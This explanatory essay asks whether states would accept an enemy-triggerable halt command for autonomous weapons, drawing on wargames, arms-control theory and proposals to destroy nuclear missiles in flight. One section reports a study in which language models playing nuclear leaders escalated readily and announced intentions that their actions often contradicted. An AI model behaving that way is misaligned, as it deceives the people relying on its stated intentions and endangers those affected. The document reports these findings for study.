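# Would states build a halt command that an enemy can trigger into their autonomous weapons?

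## What the proposed command is and why it has been suggested

An adversary-recognized halt command is a signal that would make one side's autonomous weapons stop attacking, even though the enemy or a neutral party helped send it. Writers on military AI have suggested similar arrangements to stop fighting that starts between machines and moves too fast for the people in charge to control. No state has publicly fielded such a command. Evidence on whether a state would do so comes from related arrangements that governments have accepted, refused or argued over, such as sea mines that become harmless when they break loose and arsenals kept locked by a neutral party.

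In the kind of situation that worries these writers, two states, North and South, each keep a fleet of uncrewed boats in a disputed strait. A northern boat swerves to avoid a fishing net and ends up heading towards a southern boat at speed. Software on the southern boat classifies the turn as an attack run and opens fire. The nearest northern boats shoot back, more southern boats join in, and the two fleets are sinking each other before an officer in either capital can see what is happening. Neither government ordered the shooting and both want it to stop, but each can call off only its own boats.

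The boats in this scene are autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, use the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which covers weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Many uncrewed weapons fall outside this definition, such as a drone that a pilot steers by video link. Altmann and Sauer also distinguish autonomous weapons from the automatic defences on warships, which have long been able to shoot at incoming missiles without a human decision, because these defences repeat a programmed action within tight limits.

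A halt command is a signal that makes a weapon stop attacking. The weapon may then hold fire, return to base or disable itself. Only the owner can send an ordinary halt command, which raises no diplomatic questions. A halt command is adversary-recognized if the opposing side can send it, confirm it or rely on it.

A halt command that an enemy can trigger creates two dangers. The first is that it is more or less a backdoor that the weapon's owner installs on purpose, a way into the controls that an enemy could use against the owner. The second is spoofing, in which a receiver takes a forged signal for a real one. A forged halt in mid-battle would leave one fleet idle in front of another that was still firing. The command also creates an engineering conflict, because it needs a receiver that stays open. Altmann and Sauer list among the attractions of autonomy that a weapon can do without a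 communications link, which an enemy might disrupt or hijack and which slows the weapon's response.

### How two firing rules can feed each other

Unwanted escalation is fighting that grows without either government choosing it. A flash war is unwanted escalation in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Two rules that each look sensible can cause one without any malfunction, as an example with invented numbers shows.

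Suppose the northern boats answer every incoming shot with $a$ shots of their own, and the southern boats answer every shot with $b$. One stray southern shot brings $a$ northern ones, which bring $a \times b$ southern ones, so each full round multiplies the volume of fire by $ab$. If $ab$ is below 1, the shooting dies out by itself. If it is above 1, the shooting grows. With $a = b = 1.5$, one shot has become about 58 after five rounds, and if a round takes ten seconds that is less than a minute. (Real fleets would run short of ammunition and targets, so the curve would flatten eventually.)

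If North is cautious, with $a = 0.8$, but South returns double the fire it receives, the product is 1.6 and the fire still grows about tenfold in five rounds. So a navy cannot tell whether its own rule is safe without also knowing the enemy's rule, which the enemy has good reason to keep secret.

By the same arithmetic, if the enemy's weapons only return fire, either side can stop the exchange by setting its own number to zero, which makes the product zero. An ordinary recall order does this. But if the southern boats, once in a fight, go on to attack every northern boat within reach, a northern government that recalls its boats first loses its fleet. Each government might stop if it knew that the other's weapons were stopping too. An adversary-recognized command would address this by producing a stand-down, in which both sides' weapons have stopped attacking but neither side has given them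 up.

The usual explanation for why a navy would hand the firing decision to such rules is competition over speed. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only in things that go faster than human reaction time, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded, as Altmann and Sauer report, that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

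### The trading halt as a model

The term "flash war" and the proposed halt command are both modelled on the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the response to it. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by an army officer, a mathematician and a lecturer in military ethics, explains the comparison. A large sale of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index set off high-frequency trading programs, which passed the falling contracts back and forth and pushed the price down further. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 9%, within five minutes according to the Center, with losses of about $1 trillion. People who stepped in made the fall worse by selling too. Investigators blamed the algorithms for much of the damage, though the Center acknowledges that the definitive cause is still unknown.

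After the Black Monday crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, which stop all trading when a major index moves too fast. The 2010 crash showed the limits of these index-wide halts, so the markets added breakers for individual stocks. When a share's price swings too violently, trading in that share pauses to give people time to see what is happening.

A trading circuit breaker works because the exchange triggers it. The halt applies to everyone at once and nobody can trade through it, so traders don't have to trust each other. No comparable authority over states exists that could order both fleets in the strait to stop, or punish the one that kept shooting.

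The Center concedes the point about central control and proposes a treaty instead. States would build a breaker into all their military AI systems and tie it to an "escalation metric", which might combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, attacks on all sides would pause or shrink, while reconnaissance kept running so that commanders could still see what was happening. The Center worries that an aggressor could stay under the threshold and still take what it wanted. A more basic problem is that the proposal does not specify who would compute the metric or send the signal, which is the main difficulty when two governments already disagree about who fired first.

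### Evidence from wargames

Nobody has observed a flash war between states, so the evidence comes largely from war games. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies field large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published a move-by-move account the same year.

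In the game, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, then held exercises with Japan during which the missile defences on the deployed warships ran fully autonomously. China only watched. Then, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side and failed. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game, and China fired missiles at their fleets in an all-out attack. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered striking Chinese carriers next.

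RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves suggests a somewhat different cause. Several of the escalations came from players who could not tell what a machine-directed move meant, or who saw an uncrewed ship as a low-stakes target. The players who sank the submarine did so deliberately, and a halt command would have been of little use at that moment because they did not want to halt. This was also only one game, and the Foundation cautions that such results depend on who plays.

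RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a captain may notice that an enemy squadron has slowed down and turned its guns away, which software might miss. An explicit halt signal would avoid this problem because the machine would not have to interpret it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that tested whether machines look for a way out at all. Three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved simultaneously each turn. Each announced an intention, then chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action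 did not have to match the stated intention.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 45 choices, or 6.9% of the total. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which are its closest parallel to the misread swerve in the strait. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one and told only that model, so the opponent saw the act without knowing it was a mistake. This happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Two of those times, an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 past the already extreme action it had picked, and the third time Gemini chose it deliberately. The models could announce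 peaceful intentions, but their actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time, so an opponent had good reason to discount an apology.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to weapons. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and game-theoretic victory conditions. The models stood in for heads of government taking turns, not for boats reacting in fractions of a second, so the study gives no evidence about speed. An earlier simulation also found escalation. All five off-the-shelf language models in it escalated, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

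League and Dawson (2026) report a contrary result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. They do not claim to know the cause, because they made just a few runs of each version and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two respects (players set their own goals, and wrote free-form moves instead of picking from a menu). If the objective is the cause, the result offers little reassurance about autonomous weapons, which go into battle with an objective by design.

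Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that there is not yet enough evidence to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, and that fear of AI accidents might even make governments more careful. The same seems true of drone fleets. Machine-speed escalation is a plausible danger whose mechanism is easy to describe, but nobody has a usable estimate of how likely it is.

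### Robots against robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has already used ground robots in combat. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*, a Romanian news report, cites the Institute for the Study of War as saying that Ukraine first attacked with ground robots in place of infantry in December 2024, near Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region. In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones controlled by a pilot miles behind the front. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) report that the Ukrainian unit claims this was a world first, but note that the claim is hard to corroborate.

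Such operations have multiplied since. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 9,000 front-line missions by ground robots in March 2026, up from 2,900 the previous November, according to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*. Much of this increase is due to a shortage of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors at most twelve fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front.

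If Russian accounts are accurate, Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman on 28 October 2026. Eighteen carried pairs of anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosive charges that would detonate with the vehicle. Russian reconnaissance spotted them, and Russian drones stopped the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, presents the clash as robots fighting robots. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November and that the reported number of vehicles and outcome both come from pro-Russian sources.

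Even if the fight at Lyman happened as reported, the robots were remotely controlled, not autonomous. Defence24 describes operators who watch the ground through a low camera on the robot and struggle to keep control of it through interference. A commander who wanted to break off such an attack could tell the operators to stop. The case for an enemy-triggered halt depends on robots that fight without operators. Interference gives both armies a reason to build such robots, because a robot that needs no link does not stop when the link fails.

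### Three ways to build the command

In a unilateral broadcast design, either side can send the signal alone, and the weapons of both sides obey it. If North's duty officer sees the shooting in the strait and transmits the agreed code, every boat within range, northern or southern, holds its fire. South does not have to consent at that moment, because it consented when it built the receiver into its boats.

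In a two-key bilateral design, the boats go on fighting until both North and South have sent their parts of the command. Engineers could build this with digital signatures, which are codes that only their holder can produce but any receiver can check. Each boat would stop once it had verified one signature from each government.

In a third-party-keyed design, a neutral body, perhaps another state or an international organization, holds the key or one of several keys. It might send the halt on its own judgement after seeing the two fleets open fire, or only when one of the governments asks. If North, South and the neutral body each held a key, the two governments could agree in advance that any two keys would stop the boats.

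## When a halt command is worth having: gains, risks and unequal sides

In any of these designs, a government has to weigh the danger of a clash that it cannot stop against the danger of a halt in the middle of a war that it needs to win. An inequality sets the two against each other. A state gains from installing the command if

$$p \cdot e \cdot L > q \cdot a \cdot V + c$$

The left side is the expected gain per year, where $p$ is the chance in any year of an unwanted clash, $e$ is the chance that the halt stops it, and $L$ is the loss the state then avoids. The right side is the expected loss per year. Here $q$ is the chance in any year of a deliberate war, and $a$ is the chance that the enemy then causes a harmful halt, one that comes when the owner needs its weapons to fight. $V$ is the loss from that halt, and $c$ is the cost of building and maintaining the command, spread over its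 lifetime.

Suppose, with invented numbers and arbitrary units of loss, that South puts the chance of an unwanted clash at 2% a year ($p = 0.02$), thinks the halt would work half the time ($e = 0.5$), and would lose 100 if the clash ran on. The expected gain from the halt is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.0. Suppose South also puts the chance of deliberate war at 1% a year, the chance that North then abuses the halt at 0.3, the resulting loss at 200 and the cost of the system at 0.1. The expected loss from having the halt is 0.01 × 0.3 × 200 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is less than the gain, so South builds it.

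If South depended more on its uncrewed boats, so that it would lose 500 from a harmful halt, its expected loss would rise to 1.6 and it would refuse. South can tolerate a chance of abuse of up to 0.45 when $V = 200$, but only up to 0.18 when $V = 500$.

Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. One of their more speculative answers is a related device called "automatic degradation", which would lock or destroy a country's own weapons or AI systems if that country launched a first strike. They write that the greater the penalty, the surer the country would want to be that an enemy could not manipulate the trigger.

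They also suggest that forging a valid message may be harder than blocking one, which often takes only jamming. If so, digital signatures could keep $a$ low against an enemy that has no key, though jamming would still reduce $e$. Signatures do not protect against an enemy that holds a genuine key, as it would in the unilateral broadcast design.

### Stronger and weaker sides

A state that expects to win an escalation has less to gain from stopping it. If North thinks it would lose only 40 in an unwanted clash, because its fleet would soon prevail, it gains 0.4 from the halt. The halt's downside is still 0.7, so North refuses it. North may even find the danger useful, since a weaker neighbour that fears a clash will keep its boats at a distance.

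A weaker side has more to lose from a clash and so more reason to want a way out. If $L$ is 200 for South, its gain is 2.0, which is enough to justify the halt even when $V$ is 500. But $V$ may be higher still if South depends on cheap autonomous weapons to stay in the war. At $V = 700$, South would lose 2.2 by having the halt, so it refuses, even though it has more to gain from the halt than North does.

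This combination is quite plausible, because states that could never afford a large navy can still obtain autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer think that any country already developing armed remote-controlled drones could obtain autonomous weapons of some military use. By their count, the number of such countries rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. Autonomy depends largely on software, which is easy to copy and vulnerable to theft.

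The stronger side can also be the one that wants a halt command more. Suppose North has twenty crewed destroyers as well as robot boats, while South has only robot boats. A halt that stops both sides' autonomous weapons leaves the destroyers free to fire. $V$ is therefore small for North and enormous for South, so South would have good reason to refuse unless the destroyers had to hold fire too. Strong powers have favoured restraints on cheap weapons before. In 1907, for example, Britain sought tighter rules on sea mines than Germany would accept.

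Whether a side will want the command therefore depends on how it expects an escalation to end and how well it could fight with its robots switched off, not only on whether it is the stronger side.

Even if the inequality holds for both governments, they may not reach a deal. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes a trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best deal it can get, an idea it traces to the strategist Thomas Schelling. North and South could agree that a halt is useful and still argue for years over whether it covers destroyers. Patell and Guest describe a worse version of this problem, in which states negotiating over what should lock or unlock a weapon each have an incentive to push for conditions they secretly know how to spoof.

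But mixed motives need not prevent an agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, writes that arms control can serve disarmament, stability or advantage, and argues that successful agreements have served several of these aims at once. On that view, North could sign because the halt favours its destroyers and South because it fears a clash, provided that South still expects the halt to do it more good than harm.

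### Why proving that the halt works makes it less safe

Each side also needs some assurance that the other's weapons would stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that providing this kind of assurance is the main obstacle to arms control in general. The usual explanation for why states keep arming, at great expense, is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could open its bases and let its rival look. But the rival would then also see things the state wants to keep hidden.

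In their model, state B may arm in secret while state A watches. B loses the benefits of the deal if its arming succeeds, because A then finds out, or if the attempt fails but A detects it. If $\lambda$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period and $\tau$ the chance that A detects it, B loses those benefits with probability $\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)$. Letting in inspectors raises $\tau$, but it also teaches A things that would help in a war. Once A has learned enough, it does better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal.

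So $\tau$ has to be high enough to deter B from cheating and low enough that A doesn't exploit what it learns. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond compliance, the two states in the model would always reach a deal. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both sides can arm, as both could in the strait.

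Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life, so inspecting it would have shown the United States how to get at him. Iraq's fear of this was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because the Admiralty worried that they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down.

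A halt command makes the trade-off worse because an inspector who checks it is studying a way into the weapon, while one who counts missiles may only pick up secrets that happen to be nearby. To convince North, South would have to show that every boat carries a receiver, that the firing software obeys it, and that no officer can switch it off. North's engineers would need to see the receiver and at least some of the code, and could use what they learned to jam the receiver and predict how the software will behave.

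The checking might not prove much anyway. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let outsiders inspect the software that runs its weapons, and point out that a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a state can cheat, the more closely its rival has to watch. The model slightly understates the difficulty, because it assumes that A finds out as soon as B's arming succeeds. North might not discover that South had disabled the receivers on its boats until North sent the halt and they kept firing.

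Openness raises both $e$ and $a$ in the inequality. North will rely on the halt, and fit receivers to its own boats, only if it believes South's receivers work. But the more South reveals, the easier the halt is to abuse. The table gives invented values for three levels of openness and keeps the other numbers from the first example.

| What South reveals | $e$ | $a$ | Gain | Price if $V = 200$ | Price if $V = 500$ |
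|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| A working demonstration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| The full code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

With $V = 200$, only the demonstration is worthwhile. With $V = 500$, nothing is.

Arms control has a poor record with similar technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, inspectors need extensive access, which exposes a lot of sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place drones and cyber weapons in it.

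Their worked example is anti-satellite weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held three unsuccessful rounds of talks on these weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections close enough to help with verification could disclose too much.

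With a halt command, the inspector instead has to tell a weapon that would halt from one that would not. That is probably harder, because the two can be the same boat running different software.

But states have sometimes found a narrower way to check. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles of that class. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but the Soviet Union refused, and Washington itself eventually found them too dangerous. American negotiators then devised a sensor for a missile factory. Coe and Vaynman explain that it would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

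The nearest equivalent for the strait would be a joint exercise in which North sends the halt and watches the southern boats stop, without seeing any code. This would show that the boats stop on command that day, but not whether they would do so in a war or whether South is building others without a receiver. Patell and Guest also worry about this last form of evasion.

Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a neutral monitor that would see everything but report only whether each side was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep its files from the enemy. The inspectors whom the CIA penetrated in Iraq worked for a United Nations body, so neutrality does not guarantee that a monitor can keep its files secret.

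States may also find it easier to agree on an explicit signal because it is simple. Patell and Guest contrast a weapon that must determine whether an attack has begun with one that only has to track its own location to stay out of forbidden territory. They argue that the location rule is easier to agree on and may be harder to fool. Checking whether a valid signal has arrived is similarly simple.

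States also sign some agreements with little monitoring. CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), an announcement for a book by Vaynman, describes one route to arms control she identifies, in which states use lightly monitored deals to hedge against uncertainty. A halt command could be such a hedge, although a state that depends heavily on its autonomous weapons would risk a lot by adopting one.

### Guessing at the probabilities

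One objection to the inequality is that nobody knows what numbers to put into it. In the first example, South builds the halt if $p$ is above 0.014, or one unwanted clash in about 71 years. The example assumed one in 50 years. No flash war is on record, so there is no evidence to distinguish the two rates.

The other terms are not much better. If the cost $c$ is small enough to ignore, the condition becomes

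$$\frac{p}{q} \cdot \frac{e}{a} \cdot \frac{L}{V} > 1$$

In the first example the product is about 1.7. If each of the three ratios might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true value could be from 0.06 to 45. That range is too wide for the calculation to settle a government's decision.

The inequality still helps locate a disagreement. Two officials who disagree about the halt may agree on the danger of a clash and differ only over how much the navy would suffer if an enemy abused the halt. The navy will supply much of that estimate, and it has interests of its own. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership came to accept INF inspections partly because it decided that its military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

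A designer can make some of the unknowns matter less. Suppose the halt lapsed after ten minutes unless both governments renewed it, and that this cut South's loss from a harmful halt from 200 to 80. Even if North were certain to abuse the halt in a war, South's expected loss would be 0.01 × 1 × 80 + 0.1 = 0.9, still below the gain of 1.0. South could then go ahead without estimating $a$. But ten minutes might be too short for two governments to agree on anything, which would lower $e$, and an enemy that was ready could do great damage in that time. A government may also refuse on principle to weigh the loss of a war by its probability.

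### Whether a halt would make leaders bolder

The inequality also treats $p$ as fixed, but leaders who believe they can stop a clash may be more willing to risk one. They might send their boats closer to the enemy's or give them looser firing rules.

It wouldn't take much of this to cancel the benefit. In the first example, South's expected loss from unwanted clashes is 2.0 a year without a halt. With one, it is 1.0, plus the price of 0.7. If bolder behaviour raises the chance of a clash from 2% to 2.6% a year, the total is back at 2.0 and the halt has achieved nothing. (The chance of deliberate war could rise too, if North comes to think that it can switch off South's fleet.)

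Uncrewed weapons already seem to have had this kind of effect. Altmann and Sauer argue that these weapons have made force likelier where the risk to a crew would once have made leaders hesitate. Lin-Greenberg (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022) calls this the emerging consensus among drone scholars but adds that it covers only the start of a conflict. What happens after someone shoots down a drone may be different.

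In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump stressed that there had been "nobody in the drone".

Lin-Greenberg tested the difference by giving teams of national security professionals a scenario in which an enemy shoots down an American military aircraft. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew and kept everything else the same. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk he gave, no team proposed a retaliatory strike after losing a drone, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. In MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says this is because the side that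 sent the drone has lost a machine but no person.

This partly answers the objection. If a halt encourages leaders to send out more robot boats, there may be more clashes, but each one may be less likely to turn into a war. The answer is only partial because the players in these games had time to discuss what to do. In a flash war, the fighting escalates without officers deciding anything, so whether they are angry makes no difference.

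The result is probably more relevant to the hours after a halt. If a clash has wrecked a few dozen boats but killed no sailors, the two governments should find it easier to leave the weapons switched off. But leaders who expect a clash to end with so few losses have less reason to avoid the next one.

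## Remote destruction of nuclear missiles in flight

The closest historical parallel to a halt command that an enemy can trigger is a device that would let a country destroy its own missile by radio after launch. Such devices are routine on test flights, but the American military rejected them for missiles that carry nuclear warheads because the Soviet Union might learn to set them off. In one respect, they were much easier to accept than a halt command for the boats in the strait, because only the owner would have held the code.

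On a test flight, a range safety officer watches the missile and can blow it up if it strays. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) mentions an officer who came within seconds of destroying the third Trident II test missile, and another who destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle exploded.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to add self-destruct charges to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in mid-flight. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, take this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. They also credit General Thomas Power, an early commander of SAC, with the remark that a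 recall or self-destruct mechanism would give agents a way to "dud" the weapon.

Strategic Air Command could tolerate a fault that disabled one missile, but a stolen destruct signal might disable the whole force at once, which would make the American threat to retaliate empty.

SAC seems to have been just as wary of locks that work before launch. A former Minuteman launch officer, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, recalls that SAC set the locks to all zeros and that crews had a checklist step to make sure no other digit had been entered by accident. By his account, SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about safeguards interfering with a wartime order.

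### The 1971 Accidents Agreement

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers accidental or unauthorized incidents that might set off one of their nuclear weapons. Under Article 2, the country that owns the weapon must notify the other at once and "make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it before it does damage. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that this created an international obligation.

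Frankel points out that the owner of a missile in flight can meet the obligation only by remote control, and by 1990 the United States had deployed nothing that could do this. The article requires an effort, not a result, so a government can arguably comply without owning a destruct device, which may be part of why it was easy to sign.

Few people seem to have remembered the clause. Frankel notes that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency left it out of its summary of the agreement. He searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors for official studies of remote destruction, and asked former senior officials, but found none. If none existed, the armed services rejected the device without working out how secure it could be.

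### Frankel's design

Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, devised his own system for destroying nuclear missiles in flight. It would detect an unauthorized launch, alert a control centre where someone would decide what to do, send the destruct signal, and keep the other country informed throughout.

Ballistic missile launches are the easier kind to detect. Sensors or radar near the silos would register the launch, and early-warning satellites would detect the engines' heat, as American satellites already did with Soviet launches. Satellites or ships' radars could detect missiles launched from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat to be detected this way, so Frankel would have each one carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. Because cruise missiles take hours to reach their targets, the transmitter could delay the signal until it no longer revealed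 the launch position.

Only the people entitled to order a launch can say that a launch was unauthorized, so they also decide whether to destroy the missile. Frankel adds that different people must run the launch equipment and the destruct equipment at any level without authority to decide on a launch, and that if leaders delegate the authority to launch, they must delegate the authority to destroy to the same level.

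The signal then has to reach a missile that is usually beyond the horizon, so it goes by satellite. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the earth's rotation, would cover most flight paths. To find out how strong their transmitters must be, Frankel allows for 50 different codes of 32 bits, each sent six times within ten minutes with long silences in between. That comes to 160 bits per second. The power needed is

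$$P = 100 \cdot kT\Delta\nu \cdot \frac{4\pi R^2}{G\sigma}$$

Here $kT\Delta\nu$ is the electrical noise in a room-temperature receiver operating at this rate, about $6.6 \times 10^{-19}$ watts. The factor of 100 makes the signal stand out from the noise even after losses. The fraction describes how the signal weakens over the distance $R$, which Frankel takes as 42,000 kilometres. The satellite's dish concentrates the signal 158-fold ($G$), and the missile's antenna collects it over an area of about eight square centimetres ($\sigma$). The required transmitter power is about 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. Most of the cost would come from launching the satellites and fitting antennas and receivers into the re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry the warheads back into the atmosphere.

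Frankel wants the other side to be able to see that the missile has been destroyed. Using the signal to disarm the warhead quietly would be simpler, but the country in its path would still see it coming and might retaliate. Ordinary explosives would be enough while the engines are burning, though deciding to destroy the missile could easily take longer than the burn. Once the warhead is in space, an ordinary explosion is less convincing, because the owner could stage one that left the warhead intact and on course. The surest proof would be to detonate the warhead itself at very low yield near the top of its flight, where satellites could detect the x-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where radar can detect it more easily, and switch on a beacon.

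This kind of proof would be harder to give in the strait, because a boat that has obeyed a halt command looks much like one that is reloading, whereas a warhead that has exploded cannot resume its attack.

### Keeping the code from the enemy

The destruct code in Frankel's system is a random number that matches one stored in the missile. An enemy who intercepts one code learns nothing about the next. A 32-bit code has $2^{32}$ possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A computer might broadcast them all in seconds, so the receiver accepts only a limited number of tries, however fast they arrive. If it allows 100, an enemy's chance of guessing the code is about one in 43 million, which is below Frankel's upper bound of one in a million. Even an enemy who made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles would have only about one chance in 43,000 of destroying any of them.

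(For the boats, a limit on guesses could cause a different problem. Someone who wanted the fighting to continue could use up the permitted tries with junk, and the boats would then reject the real signal.)

The owner would change the codes regularly, which means sending new ones between the missile field and the control centre. Frankel disguises each new code with a key, a second random number that both ends already have. In his example the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The sender compares them digit by digit, writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. An eavesdropper hears only this result. The control centre compares it with the key in the same way to recover 011010.

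A spy inside the system is a more serious threat. At a single missile field, a spy could steal the codes for only a small part of the force, but more codes are kept together higher up the chain of command. Frankel would therefore keep the codes for different missiles at separate centres. He would also split individual codes, so that a thief would need pieces from two or more centres. The system could accept, for example, any three pieces out of five, so that losing one centre would not block a genuine order. The same technique could divide a command between rival governments, but in Frankel's design the missiles' owner keeps every piece.

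### Turning the mechanism off before a war

Frankel concedes that no arrangement can eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him in February 1989, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

Frankel's answer was a second code, the "disable code". The destruct mechanism stays on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president has irrevocably decided on war, the control centre can send the disable code, either before the launch order goes out or after the missiles leave. The missiles then ignore the destruct codes, even if an enemy has stolen all of them, and nobody can switch the mechanism back on remotely.

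Frankel makes one exception and would leave the mechanism on if the president launches on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, because the warning may be false. A stolen code would still work while the mechanism is on.

The disable code protects the owner, but it means an enemy cannot count on the halt command working in a war. Frankel argues that each side benefits when the other installs a destruct system. The Soviet Union would have gained from an American system if a single missile had been launched by accident or without authorization. It would have gained nothing in a deliberate American attack, because the United States would have turned the system off first.

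Suppose South gave its boats a disable code of this kind. North could then no longer abuse the halt in a war that South had decided to fight, so $a$ in the inequality would fall close to zero. But North would again be unable to tell whether the southern receivers were on. Letting North see when South disabled them would not help much, since North would take it as a sign that an attack was coming.

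If a clash began that neither government chose, the halt could still work, because nobody would have sent the code that disables the receivers beforehand. But in the tense week before, when neither government knew whether war was coming, a cautious navy would be tempted to disable its receivers early, which would remove the halt just when an accident was most likely.

The disable code also suits missiles better than autonomous boats. A nuclear missile launches only when someone orders it to, and that person can send the disable code with the order. An autonomous boat under surprise attack starts fighting without an order, so if North attacked and sent the halt in the same minute, South might not have time to turn off its receivers.

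### How much risk a president should accept

Frankel thinks that during the Cold War an authorized launch may not have been much likelier than an unauthorized one. That gives a rough way to test SAC's refusal. If $p$, now the yearly chance of an unauthorized launch, equals $q$, the chance of a deliberate war, and the cost is small, the inequality reduces to

$$\frac{e}{a} \cdot \frac{L}{V} > 1$$

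If an unauthorized launch would be as disastrous as losing the use of the missiles in a war, the device is worth having whenever it is more likely to stop such a launch than an enemy is to abuse it in a war. Even if the launch were only a hundredth as bad, a device that worked 90% of the time would be worth having as long as the chance of abuse stayed below 0.9%. Frankel's codes might well keep it that low.

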